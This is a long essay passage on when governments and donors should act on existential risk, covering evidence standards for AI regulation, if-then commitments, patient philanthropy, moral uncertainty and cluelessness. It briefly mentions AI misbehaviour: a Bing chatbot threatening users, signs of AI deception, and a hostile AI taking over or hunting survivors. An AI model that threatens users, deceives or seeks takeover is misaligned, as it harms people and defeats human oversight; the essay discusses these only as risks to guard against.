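How sure a government should be before acting depends on what the rule costs. Suppose a rule costs C and would prevent all the harm if the government adopted it now. If the government waits for proof, it will pay for the rule only if the danger is real, but by then it will be too late to prevent harm worth 10. If p is the probability that the danger is real, acting now is better when

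p > C / (C + 10)

The probability p has to be above about 5 per cent for a reporting requirement that costs 0.5, but above 50 per cent for a ban that costs 10. Requiring the same strength of evidence for both would therefore be a mistake.

### Caution or delay?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent future harms from advanced AI, and argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we have no past data to check estimates of the risk from highly advanced AI against. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers say that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal policy". Requiring strong evidence is reasonable for a rule as expensive as the ban in the example, especially if it would be hard to repeal.

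Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence leaves out important risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also learn less about harms that are hard to measure. A good safety record can be misleading too, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

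Casper and colleagues add that industries have often called for more evidence in order to put off regulation, in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

This history is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that every call for more evidence is a delaying tactic. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, while the evidence about AI catastrophes is much less direct. Casper and colleagues accept that people who ask for more evidence have varied motives, and that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone some rules.

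### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it. Ignorance can be a reason to postpone the first kind, such as a ban on certain uses. But they argue it is a reason to adopt the second kind now, because requiring developers to register powerful models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers would produce the missing evidence.

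Without such rules, companies may have a reason not to look for problems or write them down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault could be used against them in court. So a government that waits for evidence could be waiting for documents that companies have been advised not to create.

Developers might object to the paperwork, or fear that these rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the burden is fairly light, and that policymakers would adopt stricter rules only if the new information convinced them that such rules were needed. The European Union, South Korea and California have passed laws with transparency requirements for AI, but Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to judge their effects.

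### Agreeing in advance when to act

Another proposal is to decide now what evidence would justify action later. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how a company or regulator could choose a "tripwire" capability, such as being able to give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, and commit to particular safeguards for any model that has it. Less dangerous models would not need these expensive safeguards. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive could still agree on what to do if it does.

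Anthropic, the developer of Claude, adopted such a policy in 2023. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led it to build better safeguards and encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies, but that telling when a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company also supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

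Anthropic applied stricter safeguards as a precaution despite its uncertainty. It found that this uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. In February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

People may also change the conditions when the time comes to act on them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already met, or nearly met, conditions that people might have set in 2020 for pausing its development, such as signs of deception, and that companies should therefore pause now. Nobody made those commitments, so we can't know what people would have agreed to, but the argument is a good reason to write down precise conditions early.

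Even precise conditions do not settle what to do when the tests are inconclusive. A company could release the model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or hold it back until there is good evidence that it is safe. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* mentions frameworks that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. If a commitment doesn't specify which rule applies, the company will have to decide under pressure from competitors, when it has the most to gain from going ahead.

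## Saving money or studying first

Someone who puts off acting on existential risk can still prepare by investing money to spend later or by funding research. The economist Philip Trammell has done much to develop the case for investing, an approach known as patient philanthropy. Founders Pledge, an organisation for entrepreneurs who give to charity, has set up a fund to do this with an initial $1 million.

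### The case for patient philanthropy

MacAskill (2020) calculates in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that a fund earning 5 per cent a year after inflation would be 17,000 times as large after 200 years. The $1 million would become about $17 billion. If the return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of the economy would also become about seven times as large. A civilisation that could last for billions of years would lose only a tiny part of its future by waiting 200 years.

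Most other donors want results soon, which Trammell gives as another reason for patient donors to save. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) models funders who pay for the same public good but differ in how patient they are. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell found that patient funders invest everything they have for long periods in a variety of circumstances.

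Later donors may also know more. In one of MacAskill's examples, you have a 60 per cent chance of spending some money well, and someone in the future would have an 80 per cent chance. If success is worth 1, passing the money on raises its expected value from 0.6 to 0.8.

If twice the money does twice the good, research that improved your own chances by the same amount, from 0.6 to 0.8, would be worth up to a quarter of the fund, because the remaining three-quarters would then do as much expected good as the whole fund would have done without the research (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6). Studying first can therefore be worthwhile even if the money doesn't grow. MacAskill lists several questions whose answers could change a donor's priorities, such as how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone and how likely civilisation would be to recover from a smaller one. But the owners of a fund that only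 invests are relying on other people to answer them.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that poor people who are given $10 billion can invest it themselves, so holding the money back for them may gain nothing. This is a good objection to saving on behalf of people alive today, but it is weaker when the money is for people who do not exist yet and so cannot invest it.

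### Is this an unusually influential time?

Even a large fund may achieve little if the best opportunities are gone. In Trammell's basic model, the good a donor can expect to do at a given time depends on how much they spend, how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls, and how good the opportunities are then. MacAskill calls this last factor "influentialness". It can be low because there is little useful to do, or because people don't know enough to recognize what is useful.

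Parfit wrote that we live during the "hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period if we act wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill gives two arguments against thinking that we are among the most influential people who will ever live.

One argument that we are unlikely to be unusually influential is based on how many people there might be. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, before we look at any evidence. With only a hundred trillion people, the chance is still 1 in 100 million. To raise that to 1 in 10, we would need evidence at least ten million times more likely if we were that influential than if we were not. For a barely significant result in a medical trial, the equivalent factor is about 3. The arguments that AI or engineered pathogens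 make our time decisive are informal, and MacAskill thought it more likely that they contained a mistake than that we are so influential.

MacAskill also argues that influence has grown over time. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that women mattered less than men, and did not know about the danger from asteroids. We would be glad if this person had saved their money for us. The case is less clear for someone in 1970, but scientists did not develop the idea of nuclear winter until the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after 1984. If knowledge continues to improve, people in 2200 may likewise wish that we had saved our money for them.

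MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in some ways. Humanity still lives on one planet, where anyone can communicate with almost anyone else, and the economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. Even at 2 per cent a year, after 10,000 years the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth brings new technologies quickly, and some of them could be decisive. But this applies equally to the next few centuries and the next few years, so it doesn't show that a donor should spend now.

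In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticises both arguments and finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous. The argument from numbers is also much weaker when applied to a donor's decision. The owners of a fund that could last a thousand years can choose between a hundred decades. If each is equally likely to be the best time to spend, this decade starts with a 1 per cent chance. Evidence that is 11 times as likely if this decade is the best than if it is not would raise that to 10 per cent. MacAskill correctly replies that now is still unlikely to be the best time, but ordinary evidence could change our minds.

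### Growth against loss

A war could destroy a fund, a government could seize it, or later managers could use it for something else. If the yearly return is r and the yearly chance of losing the whole fund is h, its expected size after T years, as a multiple of its starting size, is

[(1 + r)(1 − h)]ᵀ

The fund grows in expectation when h is less than r/(1 + r), which is slightly below r. With a return of 5 per cent, the limit is about 4.8 per cent. Here are two funds with that return, one on each side of the limit:

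| Yearly chance of loss | Chance of lasting 50 years | Size if it lasts | Expected size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 11.5 | 4.2 |
| 8% | 1.5% | 11.5 | 0.18 |

The owners of the safer fund should wait if they expect a dollar in 50 years to do at least about a quarter as much good as a dollar now. The owners of the riskier fund should wait only if they expect it to do more than five and a half times as much good. In MacAskill's example, better knowledge raises the chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent, which makes each dollar only a third more effective.

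Expected size can also make waiting look better than it is. After 200 years, the safer fund has an expected size of about 300 times its starting size, but there is a 98 per cent chance that it no longer exists. The average is high because the fund has grown 17,000-fold in the remaining 2 per cent of cases. A fund that large would probably run out of the best projects and have to pay for less useful ones. If the good it does grows only with the square root of its size, waiting 200 years multiplies the expected good by about 2.3 instead of 300.

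Existential catastrophe need not add much to h. Even Ord's estimate of the risk is only 0.18 per cent a year, which is small compared with a 5 per cent return. On this formula, a donor worried about extinction seems to have nearly as good a reason to save as anyone else.

### Money that comes after the catastrophe

The formula leaves out what the money is for. A malaria fund can still buy bed nets after a bad decade, but money meant to prevent extinction is useless if extinction happens before it is spent. While a donor waits, humanity also faces risks that the money could have reduced.

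Suppose that humanity faces 50 dangerous years, with a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction in each, and will then be safe. Without further protection, its chance of surviving all 50 years is 90.5 per cent. A donor has $100 million, enough to fund a programme that would halve the annual risk for the whole period. Starting it now would raise the chance of survival to 95.1 per cent.

If the donor invests the money for 30 years instead, it grows to about $432 million. Even if this is enough to remove the remaining risk completely, humanity's chance of surviving all 50 years is only 94.2 per cent, because it has no extra protection for the first 30. The donor does less good than by starting at once, despite having four times as much money to spend.

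The result is different if the danger comes late. If the first 30 years are safe and the risk is 0.5 per cent in each of the last 20, starting the programme now still gives a 95.1 per cent chance of survival, but saving for the perfect one gives 100 per cent. Donors therefore need to know when the danger will come and how the cost of reducing it will change. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no simple model of how that cost changes.

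### Which work to do early

Ord (2014) argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the best time to work on a danger depends on the kind of work. We are "nearsighted" about the future, in that the more distant a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and what would help. Someone might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safer and then find that another risk was more serious, that regulation would have worked better, or that other researchers would have done the same work anyway. They would have achieved more by waiting until the problem was clearer.

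Other work is more valuable when people do it early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early prevents more wasted effort. People who acquire skills early can use them for longer, and an organisation that becomes more efficient benefits every year afterwards. Early recruits can also recruit others. Ord thought that an extra hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though growing too fast might change the movement's values or cause it to collapse.

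Some research also has to go through stages in order, so a large fund that arrives late can't make up the lost time by paying for all the stages at once. Ord was less certain about this reason for starting early than about the others, because it was unclear how many years ahead the work would have to begin.

Ord suggested that specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much now. These are rough judgements. Ord made an exception for early research that helps show whether a risk is real or persuades other academics to take it seriously.

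Ord's advice is to study and prepare before specialising, which depends on having enough time. In the survey that Ord used, the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and the median among leading researchers was 2050. Ord therefore expected most of the risk from AI to be about 25 to 35 years away.

### When advanced AI seemed closer

By 2025 many people had come to expect advanced AI much sooner. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had "really changed" his view and took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. If it arrives that soon, a fund designed to grow for two centuries may miss the period it was meant to influence.

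Some donors responded by treating the arrival of such AI as a deadline. MichaelDickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that money will no longer matter after the "singularity", when AI transforms the world, and aims to give the same amount each year until then. This is difficult because the date is unknown. A donor who gives a tenth of the original fund each year will have half of it left if the singularity comes after five years, but will run out after ten years if it hasn't come by then.

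Ord returned to the question in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought. Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80 per cent chance that it would take between 3 and 100 years. Ord warned against waiting for this uncertainty to clear, because it will probably last until it is too late to respond well. Ord also thought that direct work on AI safety and governance had extra value now, because the field was probably more neglected than it would be later. Some slow projects were still worthwhile, in Ord's view. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord put the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so writing one keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value.

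MacAskill's new view of AI did not lead him to advise large donors to spend quickly. In a 2026 Forethought podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for saving most philanthropic money to spend during the intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI progress. Donors who invest in anticipation of it might multiply their money 10 to 100 times. They could also pay AI systems to do work they can't find enough skilled people for today.

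A tenfold return over five years is about 58 per cent a year. Under the growth and loss formula, the fund's expected value would grow as long as the yearly chance of losing it was below about 37 per cent. Few funds are that risky, so the case for saving depends mainly on how much good each dollar will do when the donor spends it.

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) replies that saving will do much less, because many future donors already own shares in AI companies and their money will grow just as fast. In Carol N's example, a donor could give $1 billion now and provide half of a year's philanthropic funding. If everyone's investments grow tenfold before they give, the donor would have $10 billion, but that would be 1 per cent of a year's funding, which would then be a trillion dollars. If influence depends on a donor's share of the total,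 waiting would make this donor 50 times less influential.

Carol N adds that new organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust, and that donors learn to give well by giving. MacAskill had suggested in a draft that a large donor might give about 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks the share should be 30 to 50 per cent.

A commenter on Carol N's post quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks saved money will come too late because, by the time donors spend it, humanity will either have lost or be doing so well that funding is plentiful. Carol N says MacAskill disagrees because he thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, and he cares more about reaching the best of them than about preventing extinction. Donors with that aim may find better opportunities during the intelligence explosion, but those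 who want to prevent a catastrophe before or during it have less reason to save, as in the example of the 50 dangerous years.

MacAskill and Davidson also warn that if donors save, new money could crowd out their contributions and their values could change. Donors could guard against a change in values by irrevocably giving their money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution, but this would make it harder for them to correct a mistake. Learning how to spend huge sums well may take years of experience that AI cannot speed up. Forethought says the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

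The two sides agree on more than one would expect from their percentages. MacAskill would still spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year on present opportunities, and thinks the best use of money now is often to enable larger and more effective giving later. Carol N thinks much ordinary giving already does this, because it creates organisations and helps donors learn what works.

How much to save also depends on how much money a field can use well. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concludes that people who can already work directly on preventing AI takeover should probably focus on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon. Funders may have more influence if advanced AI arrives later, because new projects could not train staff quickly enough to use tens of billions of dollars within a year or two. Saving money that nobody can yet spend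 well is easier to justify than withholding money from projects that are ready to start.

Some donors may save without having weighed any of this. Fortune (2026) describes how people who got rich from AI can put their shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose the charities later. The money may grow, but unless they study where to give it in the meantime, they will know no more when they choose than they do now.

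## Acting before the uncertainty is resolved

Donors and governments that act now have to choose without knowing whether humanity's future will be good. They can still compare their options, either by weighing rival moral views against each other or by looking for measures that several views support.

### Averaging over moral theories

An option's expected choice-worthiness is the average of the scores that rival moral theories give it, weighted by our confidence in each theory:

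EC(A) = Σᵢ Cr(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here A is an option, Cr(Tᵢ) is our credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is how choice-worthy A is according to Tᵢ. If only results matter according to Tᵢ, then CWᵢ(A) is the expected value of A, which already takes our uncertainty about the facts into account.

Rozendal's example of a future worth +0.5 × 10²⁴ on the total view and −0.4 × 10²⁴ on the asymmetric view shows how this works. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. One would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The other would leave that risk alone but would prevent 0.5 per cent of the bad lives in the future if humanity survived, which has an 80 per cent chance of happening. The government has 60 per cent credence in the total view and 40 per cent in the asymmetric view. In units of 10²¹, the scores are:

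| Option | Total view | Asymmetric view | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduce extinction risk | +5 | −4 | +1.4 |
| Improve the future if we survive | +2 | +2 | +2.0 |

The government should improve the future, even though that option is second-best on the view it finds more likely. If its credence in the total view were above two-thirds, it should reduce extinction risk instead. Doing nothing is not the best option at any credence.

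Finding out which view is right before choosing would still help the government, raising its expected value from 2 to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. But if it might lose the chance to run either programme while it waits, it should wait only if there is more than about a 53 per cent chance (2/3.8) that the answer will come in time.

### When theories have no common scale

These sums again assume that a unit of value means the same on both views. The asymmetric view gives a good life a tenth of the weight of an equally bad one. This could mean that good lives matter a tenth as much as the total view claims, or that bad lives matter ten times as much. Both versions rank every possible future in the same order, so the view itself gives no basis for choosing between them. But the second version multiplies all of the view's scores by ten, which changes the sum for reducing extinction risk from +1.4 to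 −13.

MacAskill and Assadi list five ways to put theories on a common scale. Three of them are easy to apply here if we assume that the best possible future would contain as much good well-being as the worst would contain bad:

| What the two views must agree on | Asymmetric scores multiplied by | Reduce extinction risk | Improve the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much worse the worst future is than an empty one | 1 | +1.4 | +2.0 |
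| How far apart the best and worst futures are | 1.8 | +0.1 | +2.7 |
| How much better the best future is than an empty one | 10 | −13 | +9.2 |

The remaining methods scale theories so that they have the same spread of value across all outcomes, or the same difference in value between two particular outcomes, such as the actual world and one in which somebody also stubs a toe. Philosophers have not agreed on a method, or even on whether such comparisons between theories are meaningful.

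Improving the future is best in every row because both views favour it. But a government with 80 per cent credence in the total view should reduce extinction risk according to the first two methods and improve the future according to the third. Its choice would therefore depend on which method is right, and nobody knows how to settle that.

With some methods, the theory with the highest stakes can also dominate the average, even if it is unlikely. Suppose we give 10 per cent credence to a theory on which the best futures are 1,000 times as good as ordinary ones, and 1 per cent to a theory on which they are 100,000 times as good. The less likely theory contributes ten times as much to the average (1,000 compared with 100). A more extreme theory could contribute even more, and the average may have no limit. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that these methods give too much weight to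 theories with enormous stakes.

Rozendal notes that theories based on rights don't assign values to options, so they can't be averaged with theories that do. Expected choice-worthiness can therefore guide someone who is unsure between a few similar theories, but it helps much less with the whole range of moral disagreement.

### Preventing the smaller catastrophes

We don't need a common scale when every view we take seriously supports the same measure. Measures against nuclear war and pandemics may have this support because, as Rozendal argues, they also prevent lesser catastrophes that would leave the survivors with a worse future.

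Rozendal draws on work by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who suggests that a global disaster could reverse social progress, increase conflict between states, help authoritarian governments take power and make it harder to regulate dangerous technology. Someone who worries mainly about future suffering has reason to fear all of these. Rozendal sees no clear reason to expect that a civilisation rebuilt after a complete collapse would be better or worse than ours.

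The argument depends on how often catastrophes kill everyone. Suppose a disaster that humanity survives adds 5 per cent to the bad well-being in Rozendal's example, a loss of 0.025 × 10²⁴ on either view. On the asymmetric view, preventing an extinction does 0.4 × 10²⁴ of harm, which is 16 times as much. A programme that prevents both kinds of disaster is therefore good on the total view whatever the ratio between them, but good on the asymmetric view only if it prevents more than 16 survivable disasters for each extinction. If each survivable disaster added only 0.5 per cent to the bad well-being, that threshold would rise to 160.

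Rozendal doesn't know whether the true ratio is that high. Civilisation might absorb most shocks but collapse completely after a severe one, and survivors might be unable to rebuild industry without the fossil fuels we have already burned. Extinction would then be nearly as likely as lesser damage, and people who hold the asymmetric view could reasonably oppose the programme.

Rozendal leaves AI out of this argument because a hostile AI system, unlike a virus or a cloud of ash, could hunt down the last survivors. But Rozendal still thinks people with nearly any moral view should support making AI safe, because AI could also produce futures much worse than extinction.

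People who firmly hold opposing views can also bargain. In the government's example, suppose a donor who accepts the total view pays to reduce extinction risk, and a donor who accepts the asymmetric view lobbies successfully against the programme, so both waste their money. If they both paid to improve the future instead, each would gain 4 by their own standards. Toby Ord calls this kind of bargain moral trade, and Rozendal recommends it to groups that disagree about the long-term future.

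### Postponing a lock-in or improving it

Another way to act before settling the moral question is to prevent anyone else from settling it permanently. MacAskill and Assadi think such a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and they distinguish between postponing a lock-in and improving it.

Governments could postpone a lock-in by putting reauthorisation clauses in major treaties, so that a treaty lapses unless they renew it. MacAskill and Assadi suggest this especially for treaties on space resources and the rights of digital minds. They also suggest a temporary ban on settling space or claiming its resources. Improving a lock-in means trying to make whatever becomes permanent as good as possible, for example by spreading power over advanced AI among several countries and companies, or by keeping would-be dictators away from the design of lasting institutions.

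Suppose a permanent treaty on space is equally likely to turn out well, with a value of 10, or badly, with a value of 2. Its expected value is 6. If a clause made governments reconsider the treaty after 20 years, they could keep a good treaty and replace a bad one with one worth 8, which would raise the expected value to 9. But they might fail to agree and be left with no treaty. If having no treaty is worth 0, the clause lowers the expected value when the chance of failure is above one-third.

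Better negotiators might instead raise the chance of a good treaty from 50 to 70 per cent at the start. A permanent treaty would then be worth 7.6. This is less than the clause could achieve, but better negotiation doesn't rely on governments being able to agree again in 20 years. It does require people to know now what a good treaty looks like, so postponing the decision is more attractive when they are very unsure about that. Improving the treaty now is more attractive when delay is impossible or dangerous.

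A measure against extinction can itself create a lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi's authoritarian world government, for example, would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently lower the value of the future by 5 per cent. To compare the two effects, they divide the impact of any action into two parts:

ΔEV = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid one. The subscript 0 marks the status quo and 1 marks the action. If a free future is worth 1, the world government adds 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 in expected value by making survival more likely and subtracts 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 by making the future worse, for a net change of −0.04.

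The world government would be the better choice if the risk it removed were above 5 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent, it could still be better if it might give up power once the danger had passed, leaving the future as good as it would otherwise have been. The chance of this would have to be above 80 per cent, but people would have to judge that chance before giving the government control of the police and the army.

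People who expect the future to be bad should also reject the permanent government, because it would make survival certain and the survivors' lives worse. They can agree with optimists on this even if they disagree about whether extinction would be a loss.

### How much do doubts about the future's value matter?

Nicholas Kruus's preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* tests how far the case for reducing extinction risk depends on the future being good. It uses an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie in which governments spend $250 billion on health systems and so reduce the risk of extinction from pandemics this century by 1 per cent of its present level. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ years of good life, this spending saves a year of life for between 13 cents and $1,600, depending on how likely such a pandemic is, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

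To represent knowing nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad, the preprint treats good and bad futures as equally likely, so they cancel out and only the people alive today count. They have about 4 × 10¹¹ years of life between them, 25,000 times fewer than before, so each year of life costs at least $3,000 and the charities are clearly better. The preprint's cost figures are about a hundred times too low for its stated inputs, but even with those figures, the charities are better in five of six estimates.

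The preprint also concludes that a 50.1 per cent chance of a good future would be enough to make the spending competitive again in four of the six estimates. This doesn't follow from its assumptions. It spreads probability evenly over the possible balances of good and bad lives, so a good future is on average half as good as it could be, and a bad one half as bad. At 50.1 per cent, the expected gain is (0.501 − 0.499) × 0.5 × 10¹⁶, or 10¹³ years of good life. This is a thousandth of the original figure, so each year costs a thousand times as much. The chance of a good future would have to be about 81 per cent to bring the cost per year below $100 in four of the six estimates.

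If the future were much larger, a much smaller margin above even odds would be enough. With 10²⁴ future lives, a 50.00000001 per cent chance of a good future would give survival an expected value of 10¹⁴ lives. But one new consideration could easily reverse an estimate that close to even.

If the future is equally likely to be very good or very bad, learning which it will be would be enormously valuable. But waiting will not provide the answer if nobody can forecast thousands of years ahead, which is the preprint's argument for complete ignorance. Even under complete ignorance, some long-term aims would still be worthwhile, such as preventing futures full of suffering.

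### Cluelessness about everything we do

A probability of 50 per cent is still a precise judgement, and someone who is truly ignorant may have no more reason to choose it than 45 or 55 per cent. This leads to a deeper objection to every option discussed so far.

Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. Driving to the supermarket changes who is born, but you have no reason to think it is more likely than staying home to produce a future dictator. In this simple case, it seems reasonable to let the good and bad possibilities cancel out. In complex cases, we have real reasons to expect good long-run effects and real reasons to expect bad ones, and no principled way to weigh them.

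In "Maximal Cluelessness", Andreas Mogensen applies this to charity. Malaria nets save children's lives, but they also affect population and economic growth, which could make extinction more or less likely. These later effects might matter far more than the lives saved. Mogensen argues that if the nets have better expected effects than granting wishes to sick children under some reasonable probabilities and worse under others, impartial concern for everyone's good doesn't require us to prefer the nets.

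Being unable to say which of two options is better is different from the options being tied. Suppose reasonable estimates of a programme's value range from −20 to +30, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the two options were equal, adding a small benefit to the programme would make it better. But adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 only changes the range to −19 to +31, and we still can't say which option is better.

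DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the problem to possibilities we have not thought of, or can picture only vaguely. A summary of the argument, DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), sets it out in three steps:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that a version of ourselves who could add up all the consequences would give it a higher expected value.
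2. If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no reason to expect that value to be higher, lower or equal.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any action is that vague.

If all three steps are right, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one action to another. DiGiovanni denies that unknown effects cancel out. Discovering a new possibility should change our beliefs about what else we have missed, and those changes may point in several directions without balancing. We may also notice possibilities because they are interesting, which would make the ones we know about a biased sample. Going with our best guess doesn't help either, because our intuitions about the distant future have no record of success, and people trying to improve that future have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their conclusions.

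Even if we agree on the order of possible futures and know exactly how a programme changes their probabilities, we may not know whether it does more good than harm. Suppose a programme moves ten percentage points of probability from a mediocre future to a good one, but accidentally moves one point from the mediocre future to a terrible one. If we can value these futures only roughly, at 60 to 70 for the good one, 30 to 58 for the mediocre one and −50 to 0 for the terrible one, the programme's value could be anywhere from −0.88 to +3.7.

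The objection also applies to keeping options open. If we don't know whether survivors will do more good than harm, we don't know whether giving them more choices is good. Research has the same problem, because it could help people find better policies or help them build new weapons. It could also draw attention away from an urgent measure that would have worked. DiGiovanni thinks the argument also applies to preventing a lock-in and to leaving resources to wiser successors.

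### Replies to the objection

Some critics reject vague probabilities altogether. Halstead, in a 2019 comment on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, argues that our credences should be precise, and that similar reasoning would leave us clueless about our own interests, though he still would not walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. DiGiovanni replies that we understand traffic well and have long experience of it, but have neither advantage when judging effects on the whole future. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show exactly how much understanding is enough.

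In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell (2026) argues that we can answer a question reasonably even when it is extremely difficult. We can be more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad than that every step of DiGiovanni's argument is right. Chappell also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects.

In the discussion below Chappell's essay, a critic imagines someone who thinks a nuclear war would be good overall because it might make the survivors more careful or leave room for kinder aliens. The critic asks why we should trust Chappell's judgement over that person's. People who were wrong about jumping off cliffs died, the critic argues, but nothing similar has corrected anyone's beliefs about the next million years. Chappell answers that any belief can be challenged this way, including the belief that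 the future will resemble the past, and that at some point we have to judge which claims are more credible.

In another reply, Chappell accepts that we may be unable to compare the final outcomes, and uses an example by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Two sealed bags each contain a holiday ticket, one for the Alps and one for the beach, and you don't know which is which. If you knew, you would have no preference, even if one of the tickets came with an extra $20. Someone now puts $20 in the left-hand bag. It seems you should take that bag, because the money is a reason in its favour and you have no reason to favour the other. Saving a life today could be like the $20. DiGiovanni rightly objects that this doesn't tell us which action has better consequences overall, but Hare's example suggests that we can sometimes choose rationally without knowing that.

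In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). Elliott Thornley won with an argument that we can rule out some options even if our probabilities are vague. Suppose option A is worth 10 on one reasonable set of probabilities and 0 on another, B is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and C is worth 4 on both. Tossing a coin between A and B is worth 5 on both sets, so it is better than C. If waiting is like C, we have an impartial reason not to wait.

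Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argued that support for an action comes in degrees. A programme worth between −1 and +99 seems better supported than one worth between −50 and +50, even though we can't be certain that either is better than nothing. Vinding suggested that research and flexible resources might do well by this standard. However, we may not know the ends of these ranges well enough to compare them. The three judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds and withheld a further prize of up to $50,000.

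*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) gives more support to a limited wait. West suggests that we are often unaware of a possibility because we haven't had time to work out what follows from facts we already know. If so, we can estimate how much we are missing, and it makes sense to think for a limited time longer and then act. The extra thinking would help with implications we could work out in a reasonable time, but not with facts about distant societies that nobody can yet observe.

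### Does cluelessness favour waiting?

If DiGiovanni's argument succeeds, it removes the impartial case against waiting. It doesn't give us an impartial reason to wait either, because the long-run effects of waiting are as hard to judge as those of acting.

The argument would favour waiting only if saving money or doing research avoided the problem while other measures did not. DiGiovanni accepts that anyone who believes this should save or do research, but doubts that these options avoid the problem. Someone who thinks they do would have to explain why we can predict the long-run effects of a large fund better than those of a vaccine programme.

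Even if we are clueless about total consequences, we still have other reasons for acting. DiGiovanni mentions honesty and compassion, and a government has duties to its citizens that don't depend on the next million years. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose setting aside the effects we are clueless about and choosing on the basis of the rest. In one version of this rule, we leave out each person for whom we can't tell which option is better. The main drawback is that the rule can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Kollin and colleagues describe a way to stop anyone exploiting this, and they conclude that the rule favours helping people in the near term.

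For the finance ministry, that could mean turning down the asteroid search. The search would cost $1.2 billion, and the chance of an impact that would kill eight billion people is 1 in 150 million, so the search would save at most about 53 lives in expectation, or one for every $22 million. Health charities can save a year of life for $100, or someone with 50 years left for about $5,000. The ministry would then have a good reason to reject the search, but also a reason to spend the money on health now instead of waiting to learn whether humanity's future is worth protecting.
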